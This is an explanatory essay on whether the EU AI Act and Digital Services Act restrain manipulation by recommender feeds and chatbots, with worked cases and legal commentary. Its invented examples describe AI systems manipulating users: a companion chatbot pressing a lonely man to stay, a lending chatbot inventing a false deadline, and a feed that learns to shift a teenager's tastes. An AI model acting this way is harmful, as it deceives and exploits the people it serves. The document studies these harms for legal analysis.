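# Does EU law cover manipulation by recommender systems and chatbots? The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the gap between them

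## The two laws and the systems in question

Two European Union laws could restrain software that manipulates its users. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets rules for online services that carry other people's content, from web hosts to social networks. Two ordinary cases raise the question of whether either law forbids what the software does or requires the company behind it to prevent it. In the first, a fifteen-year-old opens a video app to watch one clip and stays for ninety minutes, because after each clip the app plays another that she is likely to finish. In the second, a man who lives alone tells a companion chatbot that he is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and asks him to stay a little longer.

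The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021. In *Recommender Systems in the EU* (2021), the legal scholar Sebastian Felix Schwemer argued that both might regulate feeds, directly or indirectly. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, when the DSA was already law and the AI Act was still being negotiated.

### How a feed and a chatbot choose their output

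A recommender system is software that selects or ranks what a user sees, such as a social media feed. Some recommenders go by ratings or by the similarity between items, others by a profile of the user's past behaviour. They steer a great deal of what people watch: Schwemer cites Netflix's claim in 2015 that its recommender influenced about 80 percent of hours streamed, and YouTube's in 2018 that recommendations accounted for 70 percent of time watched. (Both are the companies' own figures, and old.)

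A typical large feed works in two stages. A fast filter cuts millions of posts down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to finish it, share it, comment on it or hide it. The operator gives each of those actions a weight, and the feed shows the items with the highest weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(comment) − w₄ × P(hide)

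Suppose a user has an 80 percent chance of finishing clip A and a 1 percent chance of sharing it, while for clip B the chances are 50 percent and 10 percent. If finishing has a weight of 1 and sharing a weight of 2, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.70, so A ranks higher. If the weight on sharing rises to 5, B ranks higher, with 1.00 to A's 0.85. Engineers train the model only to predict behaviour accurately, but what the feed maximises depends on the weights, which are a business decision. For a service funded by advertising, the weights usually favour a mixture of attention and activity.

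A chatbot is a system that converses with users in natural language. The chatbots at issue here run on large language models, which produce a reply one fragment of a word at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the conversation so far and any instructions from the company, and the software picks one. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment in a very large body of text. They then tune it to produce replies that score well. The score often reflects the preferences of human raters, or the output of another model that stands in for them, so it roughly measures approval. Developers can add other signals to the score, such as whether the user came back the next day, and a company that sells subscriptions to a companion app has an obvious reason to do so.

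The company may therefore have caused the plea to stay up a little longer by writing a clingy persona into the instructions or by tuning the model on user retention. Or the model may simply have reproduced how people in its training text say goodnight. The message looks the same in each case, which matters for any legal test that depends on what the company intended.

### Manipulation and corrupted systems

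Manipulation influences people by bypassing or impairing their ability to decide for themselves. Persuasion leaves that ability intact because it offers reasons or information that a person can weigh and reject. Coercion also leaves it intact in a sense, since someone facing a threat or penalty usually understands the choice but has no acceptable alternative. If the chatbot in the example had pointed out that it was only nine o'clock, it would have been using persuasion. Charging a fee for ending a conversation early would be closer to coercion. A display of hurt feelings, timed to the moment of leaving and aimed at someone the system has reason to treat as lonely, fits the definition of manipulation much better than either.

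The borders are blurry, as in the case of the feed. No single clip deceives or pressures the fifteen-year-old, so any manipulation lies in the sequence and in features such as automatic playback, which remove the moments at which she might have stopped. EU law mostly avoids the general concept of manipulation and uses narrower tests. The AI Act's ban, for example, also requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

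Software can also manipulate people because somebody has altered its outputs to serve something other than their stated purpose. Such a system is corrupted, either by outsiders or by its owner. If a network of fake accounts finishes and shares clip B, the model will raise its estimate that real users would do the same, and the feed will spread B without anyone at the company having touched it. Chatbots that draw on web pages have a similar weakness, since anyone can plant text there for them to repeat. The owner can corrupt the system by changing the weights or the hidden instructions so that it favours the owner's opinions or interests. To users, both kinds of corruption look like the normal operation of a neutral system. They are quite different legal problems, because the company is a victim of the first (perhaps a careless one) but carries out the second itself.

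### The AI Act: categories of risk

The AI Act applies to "AI systems", and inference is central to the definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Feeds produce recommendations and chatbots produce content, so a trained ranking model and a language-model chatbot both fit the definition fairly easily. A feed that sorts posts purely by time fits less easily because it infers very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) caution against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

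Most duties under the AI Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The teenager and the man at home are neither, because the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use.

The consequences of meeting the definition depend mostly on which of the Act's categories the system falls into, and one system can fall into several.

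Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright, including manipulative and deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability (Article 5(1)(b)). High-risk systems, the next category down, are lawful if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including in education, employment and law enforcement, as well as systems intended to influence how people vote. Annex I covers AI used in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. The CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute in Florence, places most social media recommender systems in the lowest category, minimal risk, which carries no obligations. The European Parliament initially wanted them treated as high-risk.

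Article 50 imposes transparency duties whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says this covers AI companions as well as customer-service bots. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect.

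The AI Act's last set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many different products. The makers of these models have their own duties, and they have additional duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

The parts apply from different dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out as follows.

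| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans, including manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50 transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new Article 5 bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
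| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Sources differ on when authorities could first enforce the original bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities and adopt penalties. The European Commission's timeline puts the start of enforcement a year later.

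### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Several of those dates are new. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council of member-state governments amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Its best-known change delayed the rules for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

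Lawmakers left the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities unchanged. They added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and one on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. "Manipulate" here means altering an image rather than influencing a person.

Under the Omnibus, a provider breaks the new bans if generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Lawmakers confined this test to the two new bans. If a similar test applied to the companion chatbot, the result would depend on whether pleas to stay were a predictable product of the design and what the company had done to prevent them.

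The Omnibus changed Article 50 less. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI took effect in August 2026 with no grace period. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page confirms that the extra four months covered only the marking of synthetic content. That period ended on 2 December. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice on marking and labelling through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and can impose common rules if it is not.

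### The DSA: duties that rise with the service

The DSA has applied to the largest services since 25 August 2023 and in full since 17 February 2024, according to *The Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a summary by the law firm Stibbe. It regulates "intermediary services", businesses that transmit or store information for others. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sorts them into four nested categories in *What are the obligations for service providers?* and notes that a company with several services may belong in more than one.

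The broadest category covers every intermediary, including those that only transmit data. Hosting services are intermediaries that store information at a user's request. Online platforms are hosting services that also disseminate the stored content to the public, so a social network qualifies but a private cloud drive does not. Very large online platforms (VLOPs) are those that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has designated as such. Search engines are a separate kind of intermediary that lets people search, in principle, the whole web. Those that reach the same threshold become very large online search engines (VLOSEs), with largely the same duties as VLOPs.

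Each tier adds obligations to those of the tiers below it, as listed in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age*. Every intermediary must publish transparency reports and have due regard to fundamental rights in its terms of service. Hosts must also provide a procedure for reporting illegal content. Online platforms must also handle complaints, explain their recommender systems and not target advertising at children. Very large services must also manage risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer a feed option that does not rely on profiling. The Commission is the main regulator of this top tier, while member states supervise the other services.

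The DSA contains the first legal definition of recommender systems in EU law, according to Schwemer. The definition is broad about content and technique. Its final wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, includes any automated means of "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". But it covers only systems that an online platform uses. Schwemer pointed out that Netflix and Spotify would therefore fall outside it, because they supply the content themselves rather than storing and spreading what users upload. The Commission's draft limited the specific duties on recommenders to very large platforms, but lawmakers widened that, and the basic transparency rule in Article 27 now binds online platforms generally (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

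Very large services must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term the AI Act uses differently. The DSA does not define the term, as the CMPF observes, but lists four areas of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic discourse and public security; and a group that includes public health, well-being and the protection of minors. Systemic risks in the DSA come from the design or use of a service, whereas in the AI Act they come from a model's capabilities, whichever service uses the model.

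### A product and a service

The AI Act grew out of product safety legislation and applies when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Its rules depend on what the system does and what it is for, and its bans apply to a start-up with a thousand users as much as to a global platform. The DSA applies to a service because of its position between users and other people's content, and its heaviest duties depend on the service's size. The starting point under the DSA is simple for the fifteen-year-old's video app, since the app spreads users' clips to the public. The companion chatbot writes its own replies and sends them to one person, so the first question under the DSA is whether it is an intermediary service at all. Under the AI Act, both products probably count as AI systems, and the argument starts with what each one does to its user.

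Some products, such as a chatbot inside a very large social network, fall under both laws. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises AI systems that are designated services or form part of one. The Omnibus's recitals (its explanatory preamble) make the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

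## What the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires

An AI system can manipulate its users without breaking the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or effect of those techniques is to distort materially how a person or group behaves, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
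- They thereby cause the person or group to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to them or to somebody else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The ban can apply both to the company that built a chatbot and to the business that runs it. Article 5 doesn't mention providers or deployers, and Evans and Nance, two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, argue that it applies to anyone who makes a banned system available, under any brand.

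The Act does not define the key terms in the list. The fullest attempt to explain them is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February, two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding. The Act's preamble also helps, mainly in the passage on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page. Lawmakers adopted the recital with the Act, so it has more authority than the guidelines, but it cannot override the Act's articles.

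The European Commission tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. But it interprets several of the bans' terms rather broadly.

### The technique

A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness. The standard examples are an image flashed too briefly to notice and a spoken message masked by music. The European Commission also includes cases where people are unaware of how an influence works or how it affects their decisions. Its examples include misdirection and altering users' sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent.

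Manipulative techniques are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness, as when a system tailors its messages to what it has inferred about one user. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. This matters for the companion chatbot's plea to stay a little longer, because the man understands the request.

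In the European Commission's view, a system can deploy "purposefully" manipulative techniques that no human intended, because its training data contained many examples of manipulation or because human raters gave manipulative replies good scores. The Commission's guidelines make an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. They offer no test for telling learned manipulation from incidental manipulation, so a good deal may depend on the company's precautions. A court could also read "purposefully" more literally, as requiring human intent, and this is probably the point on which the guidelines are most open to challenge.

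Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The word "purposefully" could grammatically apply to these too, but the European Commission treats deception as a separate type that requires no human intent. One of its examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a user's friend or relative to carry out a scam. A language model's ordinary factual errors may not count as deception if the provider has warned users about them, added safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and elections. Telling users that they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that users can still be deceived; the companion app, for example, can disclose that it is software and still claim to be lonely.

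### Distorted behaviour and a different decision

The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. This objective differs from the system's "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider describes in its manuals and marketing. Companies are unlikely to mention manipulation there. If nobody had the objective of distorting behaviour, the effect is enough. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as there is sufficient indication that the system can produce it.

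The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot offered in good faith to promote healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water, and heart attacks are a foreseeable result. Good intentions do not exempt the provider if it failed to take suitable precautions.

A distortion is "material" only if it is substantial, meaning that it makes the person appreciably less able to make an informed decision. The Commission describes an informed decision as one made with an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. The last condition is demanding, because few users of any feed or chatbot could explain how it influences them. But their ignorance alone does not show that a technique impaired their ability to decide,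 which is what the law requires.

The European Commission borrows the rest of the test from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer protection law that bans misleading and aggressive selling. Under that directive, an authority asks whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The authority does not have to prove that anyone did. Even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly. Under the AI Act, the authority would consider the average member of the group that the system targets. If the system tailors its influence so closely that the average person is not a useful guide, the authority can consider the individual instead.

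The Act refers to a "decision", which describes a purchase better than an evening of scrolling. The Commission's looser wording also covers people behaving in a way they otherwise would not have, which makes the ban easier to apply when there is no single moment of choice.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Such persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it must be open about what the system is doing and give accurate information. The European Commission counts personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on preferences that users can control. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy does not qualify. An app may also teach a language by subliminal means if its users know about this and freely consent.

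Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, including in advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation, so a particular advertisement could still break the ban because of how it works. The Commission describes AI-personalised advertising as not inherently manipulative, and treats compliance with data protection and consumer law as a sign, though not proof, that a company is complying with the ban.

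### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. The provider or deployer need not have intended it. The Act does not define "significant" either, so the European Commission lists factors for judging each case: how severe the harm is, how it combines with other harms, how many people suffer it and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Injuries, deaths and incitement to self-harm or crime meet the threshold. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not, though they can for children. Psychological harm is the hardest to assess because it can build up slowly before anyone notices.

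The number of victims counts towards significance, but the Commission also says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A system that tricked a million people out of one euro each would therefore seem to fall outside the ban.

Two of the Commission's examples concern AI companions. The first, an example of psychological harm under the ban, is an app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users emotionally dependent, and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide or violence. The second also has a human-like design, uses affective computing (software that detects or simulates emotion) to be more appealing, and keeps users more engaged. It is lawful as long as it does not otherwise manipulate or deceive people in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The same product might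 fit both descriptions, for different users or at different times, so its design alone will rarely determine whether it is lawful.

The easier examples of harmless systems include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, a music service that matches songs to listeners' moods while limiting depressing ones, and a simulated phishing attack for training staff.

If harm has not yet occurred, an authority has to assess whether it is reasonably likely. According to the European Commission, this involves asking whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. Harm from outside causes that they could neither foresee nor control does not count. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knew nothing about.

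### Exploiting vulnerabilities: Article 5(1)(b)

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". As in Article 5(1)(a), the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. But the ban does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system impaired an informed decision. According to the European Commission, the informed-decision requirement is absent because people in these groups already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and to protect themselves.

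Age covers both children, meaning anyone under 18, and older people. The Commission's examples for children include a toy that awards points and praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a game that studies each child's behaviour to time unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. The Commission also mentions human-like systems that simulate emotional responses and foster an unhealthy attachment. It distinguishes these from legitimate efforts to engage users, which respect children's autonomy and safety and do not lead to significant harm. Its examples for older people are mostly financial, such as a system that exploits cognitive decline to sell unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments.

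Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. A therapeutic chatbot that uses its clients' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products would exploit a disability. An app that blind people cannot use is inaccessible, but it would not exploit their disability because it does not target it.

The social or economic category is the least certain. Recital 29 gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The European Commission interprets the category as mainly covering stable, long-term conditions, but says that temporary unemployment, migration status and over-indebtedness may also qualify. A system that targets low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products would be exploiting people's economic situation. Targeting customers by the model of their phone would not count,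 because it is weak evidence of hardship. Accidental bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation, but it can become so if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does not correct it.

The list of vulnerabilities is closed. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, and refers such cases to Article 5(1)(a), which requires a technique and an impaired decision. The fifteen-year-old with the video app can rely on her age, but the man who lives alone with his companion chatbot has to rely on Article 5(1)(a) unless he is also old, disabled or in a qualifying economic situation.

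When both bans seem to fit, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. If the system targets a listed group or its vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) applies. If the technique would work on people regardless of those vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence, although the authority should still consider its particular effects on vulnerable users.

### A loan offer at midnight

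An invented case shows how the elements fit together. Marta takes home €1,500 a month and owes €6,000 on her credit cards. She is repaying it over three years at 18 percent interest, which costs her €217 a month. A lender to which she has given access to her bank data runs a chatbot built on a language model and tuned to maximise signed contracts. Late one night, an hour after a payment bounces, the chatbot offers to replace her debt with a six-year loan at 30 percent. (Assume that her country allows that rate.)

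Her monthly payment would fall to €181, the only figure the chatbot mentions, but her total interest would rise from about €1,800 to about €7,000. The chatbot also falsely says that the offer expires in ten minutes, and Marta signs. Nobody at the lender wrote that claim; the model had learned that deadlines increase sales.

The lender has probably broken Article 5(1)(a) as the Commission reads it. The false deadline is deceptive, and a message timed to a moment of distress is arguably manipulative too. The effect is to deprive Marta of the time and information she needs to compare the two debts, so the lender's intentions do not matter. Without the deadline, she would have kept her existing plan. She loses about €5,200, or three and a half months' pay, and a lender with her bank records could easily have foreseen the harm.

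If the chatbot instead follows a fixed script that a human wrote, it may not be an AI system, and then Article 5 does not apply, even though Marta reads the same words.

If the lender instead sets out both totals side by side, gives her as long as she likes and writes to her at noon, it has only persuaded her and has not used a prohibited technique. This is true even if she makes a bad decision and loses the same €5,200.

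If the false deadline were thirty days away, the statement would still be untrue and therefore deceptive. But Marta would have a month to work out the costs or ask for advice, so her ability to decide would hardly suffer, and it would be difficult to call the distortion material.

If Marta had already decided that morning to take this loan, the deadline did not affect her decision. That may not clear the lender, because an authority can consider how the chatbot affects the average indebted customer. The lender could also still breach the ban if Marta sees through the trick and logs off, because the ban covers systems that are likely to cause harm, and other customers will get the same message.

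If she borrows only €200 for a month, the interest is about €5 and the harm is not significant. The lender could use the same trick on 100,000 customers without breaking Article 5, assuming the Commission is right about individual effects. The lender could still break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no harm threshold.

If the new loan is no more expensive than the old debt, and Marta defaults only because her employer unexpectedly closes, the chatbot has deceived her, but the harm comes from the closure. And if the lender had tested the chatbot for false deadlines and installed a filter that missed this one message, it could argue that the deception was incidental.

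Article 5(1)(b) gives a different result in some of these variations. Over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, and if the lender uses bounced payments to choose whom to contact, it is targeting that vulnerability directly. The side-by-side totals that kept the lender from breaching Article 5(1)(a) might then not be enough, because Article 5(1)(b) requires neither deception nor an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The lender would reply that every responsible bank looks at its customers' finances. The European Commission accepts this where the bank complies with financial and consumer law and designs the service to protect and benefit vulnerable clients, but a loan that nearly quadruples Marta's interest is hard to describe in those terms. If she were lonely but solvent, Article 5(1)(b) would no longer apply and the case would again depend on the chatbot's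 technique.

### How the wording changed

Marta would have had a much weaker case under the Commission's original proposal of April 2021. Lawmakers rewrote both bans before adopting the Act in June 2024, largely following the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023.

| | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in 5(1)(a) | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in Parliament's text |
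| Distortion of behaviour | System acts "in order to" distort | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Impaired informed decision, and a decision not otherwise taken, in 5(1)(a) | Not required | Required | Required |
| Harm | Physical or psychological, caused or likely | Significant, caused or likely | Significant, caused or reasonably likely |
| Victims of harm in 5(1)(a) | Individuals | Individuals or groups | Individuals or groups |
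| Vulnerabilities in 5(1)(b) | A group's age, or physical or mental disability | A person's or group's vulnerabilities, including personality traits, social or economic situation, age, and physical or mental ability | A person's or group's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation |
| Therapy | Not mentioned in the article | Exempt from the subliminal ban if approved and with specific informed consent | Left to recital 29, which protects lawful medical treatment |

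Under the 2021 draft, the lender could have pointed out that its deadline was visible and therefore not subliminal, that Marta's loss was financial, and that nobody had acted in order to distort her behaviour. Her debts would not have brought her within the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

Some of the changes weakened the public's protection. The draft covered any physical or psychological harm, whereas the Act requires significant harm. Parliament added the conditions about an informed decision and a different outcome, which give a company two more points to contest. The final negotiators removed personality traits from the list of vulnerabilities, so a system that singles out impulsive or suggestible people now has to be challenged under Article 5(1)(a).

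### Objections to the bans, and what became of them

Much of the criticism dates from before these changes. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, concluded that the two bans might have little practical impact, partly because few vendors would admit that they meant to distort anyone's behaviour. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. Lawmakers removed the need for an admission by adding "or the effect". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should not release a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. It must build in feasible and proportionate safeguards, and is expected to rule out prohibited uses in its contracts. These measures seem to answer the objection well, although the word "purposefully" is still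 in the Act.

Lawmakers did less to address the objection to the harm requirement. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft appeared to permit manipulation as long as it was unlikely to harm an individual. They noted that harm often accumulates without any single event serious enough to prove, and that law on domestic abuse had already shifted its focus from isolated incidents to patterns of control. Recital 29 now mentions accumulated harm, and the Act covers harm to groups. But such harm is still difficult to prove, and the Act now requires it to be "significant", a higher threshold than the draft set. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested replacing the harm test with a test of what a reasonable person would consider appropriate, which is how Canada's privacy law limits the use of personal data, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

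They had also complained that the draft excluded harm arising from users' interactions with one another through a system, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. The draft recital ruled out any presumption of intent where the distortion came from factors outside the system and the company's control. Recital 29 of the Act keeps this limit but ties it to factors that the company may be unable to foresee or mitigate. A company that has observed the ratings on its dating app for years could hardly claim that it was unable to foresee discriminatory ones.

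*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposed also counting harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final text and the guidelines treat neither as a harm in its own right, so ninety minutes of lost sleep counts only if it leads to more serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum points to a similar gap in politics, where automated profiling of voters could have a "significant effect" on them under the EU's data protection law without causing "significant harm" under the AI Act.

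A high threshold can be defended, because almost all selling and campaigning plays on emotion or bias to some degree, and a total ban with very large fines is a poor way to police all of it. Other laws also still apply to conduct below the threshold. But relying on those laws raises another complaint by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, that the bans add little to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Commission replies that the AI Act protects everyone, in and outside commercial settings, and covers more than economic harm. It can also stop a product before anyone uses it. These points are true, and they matter for a chatbot that radicalises people or encourages self-harm. In a case like Marta's, though, an authority would probably find the older directive easier to use.

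Psychologists and computer scientists criticised the lack of definitions. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, proposed that manipulation distorts the process of judgment, while deception leaves the process intact but gives it false content. By that definition, the midnight timing of Marta's offer was manipulation and the invented deadline was at least partly deception. They also asked for worked examples that developers and auditors could apply, and the European Commission has supplied dozens. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as false or misleading information, which is close to their definition, but its account of manipulation depends more on autonomy, a vaguer idea.

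*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examined the terms in Parliament's text. "Personality traits" appeared six times in the amendments without a definition. Lawmakers solved this problem in Article 5(1)(b) by deleting the phrase. The paper proposed that an "informed decision" requires comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. The Commission's later description has much in common with this, and also includes understanding the AI's influence. Its account of subliminal techniques closely resembles a broad definition the paper recommended, under which a technique can be subliminal even if a person notices the stimulus, as long as they are unaware of how it influences them.

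They also warned against equating manipulation with secrecy, since people often know when someone is guilt-tripping them. Recital 29 covers manipulation that people are aware of. They questioned Parliament's exemption for therapy because the EU's medicines agency did not regulate digital therapeutics. Recital 29 now protects medical treatment only if it complies with the applicable law and medical standards, which addresses their concern less well where those standards are undeveloped.

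Franklin and colleagues proposed that the ban cover preferences as well as behaviour. They argued that a system which learns what people like also changes what they like, and that the harmful behaviour may follow much later. The Act still refers only to behaviour, although the European Commission includes effects on the formation of opinions and beliefs when it discusses impaired decisions. Someone would still have to show that a slow change in taste led to a later act and then to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the opinion-formation criterion highly subjective and expects authorities to struggle to apply it.

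Subliminal techniques posed the opposite problem, because many of them probably don't work. In the most famous demonstration, recounted by Zhong and colleagues, James Vicary flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in 1957 for 1/3000 of a second at a time. He reported that popcorn sales rose by 57.7 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent. Researchers have repeatedly challenged the experiment's integrity, and later studies of priming, in which exposure to certain words is supposed to alter behaviour, have failed to replicate. Some scholars wanted to delete subliminal techniques from Article 5. Zhong and colleagues preferred to keep them because AI could find the stimulus and duration that work on each individual, although they knew of no concrete evidence that any system had done so. The dispute matters less under the final wording, because an authority can instead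 show that a technique is manipulative or deceptive.

Boine (2025) argues in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* that the additions do not go far enough. She says the Act still focuses too narrowly on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation, and relies on mistaken assumptions about human rationality. A test based on informed decisions does assume that people would have decided well if left alone, but much of what they do online is habit. Boine proposes defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves" and interpreting the existing terms more broadly.

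The Commission has supplied some of that breadth, most obviously by accepting that a system can learn to manipulate without any human intending it. On rationality, its guidelines cite *Compass Banca*, a Court of Justice judgment of November 2024, which held that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's capacity to decide. That makes the assumed person more realistic, but the ban still requires an impaired decision to be shown, which Boine's definition would not.

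Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, made a related criticism of the list of vulnerabilities, arguing that the draft's concept of group-level vulnerability was inadequate when machine learning can find and exploit weaknesses in one person's decision-making. Article 5(1)(b) now protects "a natural person" as well as groups, but only if the weakness is due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. A user's inability to resist an offer after an argument with his wife is the kind of vulnerability Cohen had in mind. Only Article 5(1)(a) can cover a system that exploits it, and that provision requires proof of a prohibited technique and an impaired decision.

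## A feed built to hold attention: TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed is the closest real counterpart to the fifteen-year-old's video app. It plays short videos one after another, and a recommender system chooses each one largely based on how the user reacted to earlier ones. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental-health recommendations, describes watch time as the main factor in what the algorithm recommends.

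The feed adapts quickly. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used test accounts that searched for a single topic and watched 25 videos about it. Of the next 200 videos in the feed, 89 were on topic when the topic was cooking, 89 when it was sports betting and 76 when it was fitness. The accounts watched everything on topic and skipped everything else, so they stuck to one topic more strictly than most people do.

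Giving people more of what they like may seem harmless. Some computer scientists worry that a feed can also change what people like.

### How a feed can change what its user wants

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modelled users whose preferences determine how much they engage with each item and shift slightly with what they see. A system that maximises engagement over a long period can then raise the same score either by finding videos that suit the user's taste or by moving that taste towards videos that produce more engagement.

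An invented example shows why planning matters. Suppose a feed contains only cooking videos and dieting videos. The fifteen-year-old finishes 60 percent of the cooking videos, however many she sees. At first she finishes only 50 percent of the dieting videos, but each one she sees raises that share by ten percentage points, up to 90 percent. The system earns one point for every video she finishes.

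| Videos shown | Expected points, cooking only | Expected points, dieting only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that maximises the chance of her finishing the next video always picks cooking, because she is more likely to finish a cooking video (0.6) than a dieting video (0.5), and her taste doesn't change. A system that plans ten videos ahead picks dieting. It starts slightly worse but earns 8 points instead of 6, because from the fifth video on she finishes 90 percent of the dieting videos. Nobody programmed the system to promote dieting. If someone asked her the next day, she might well say, correctly, that the feed shows her what she likes.

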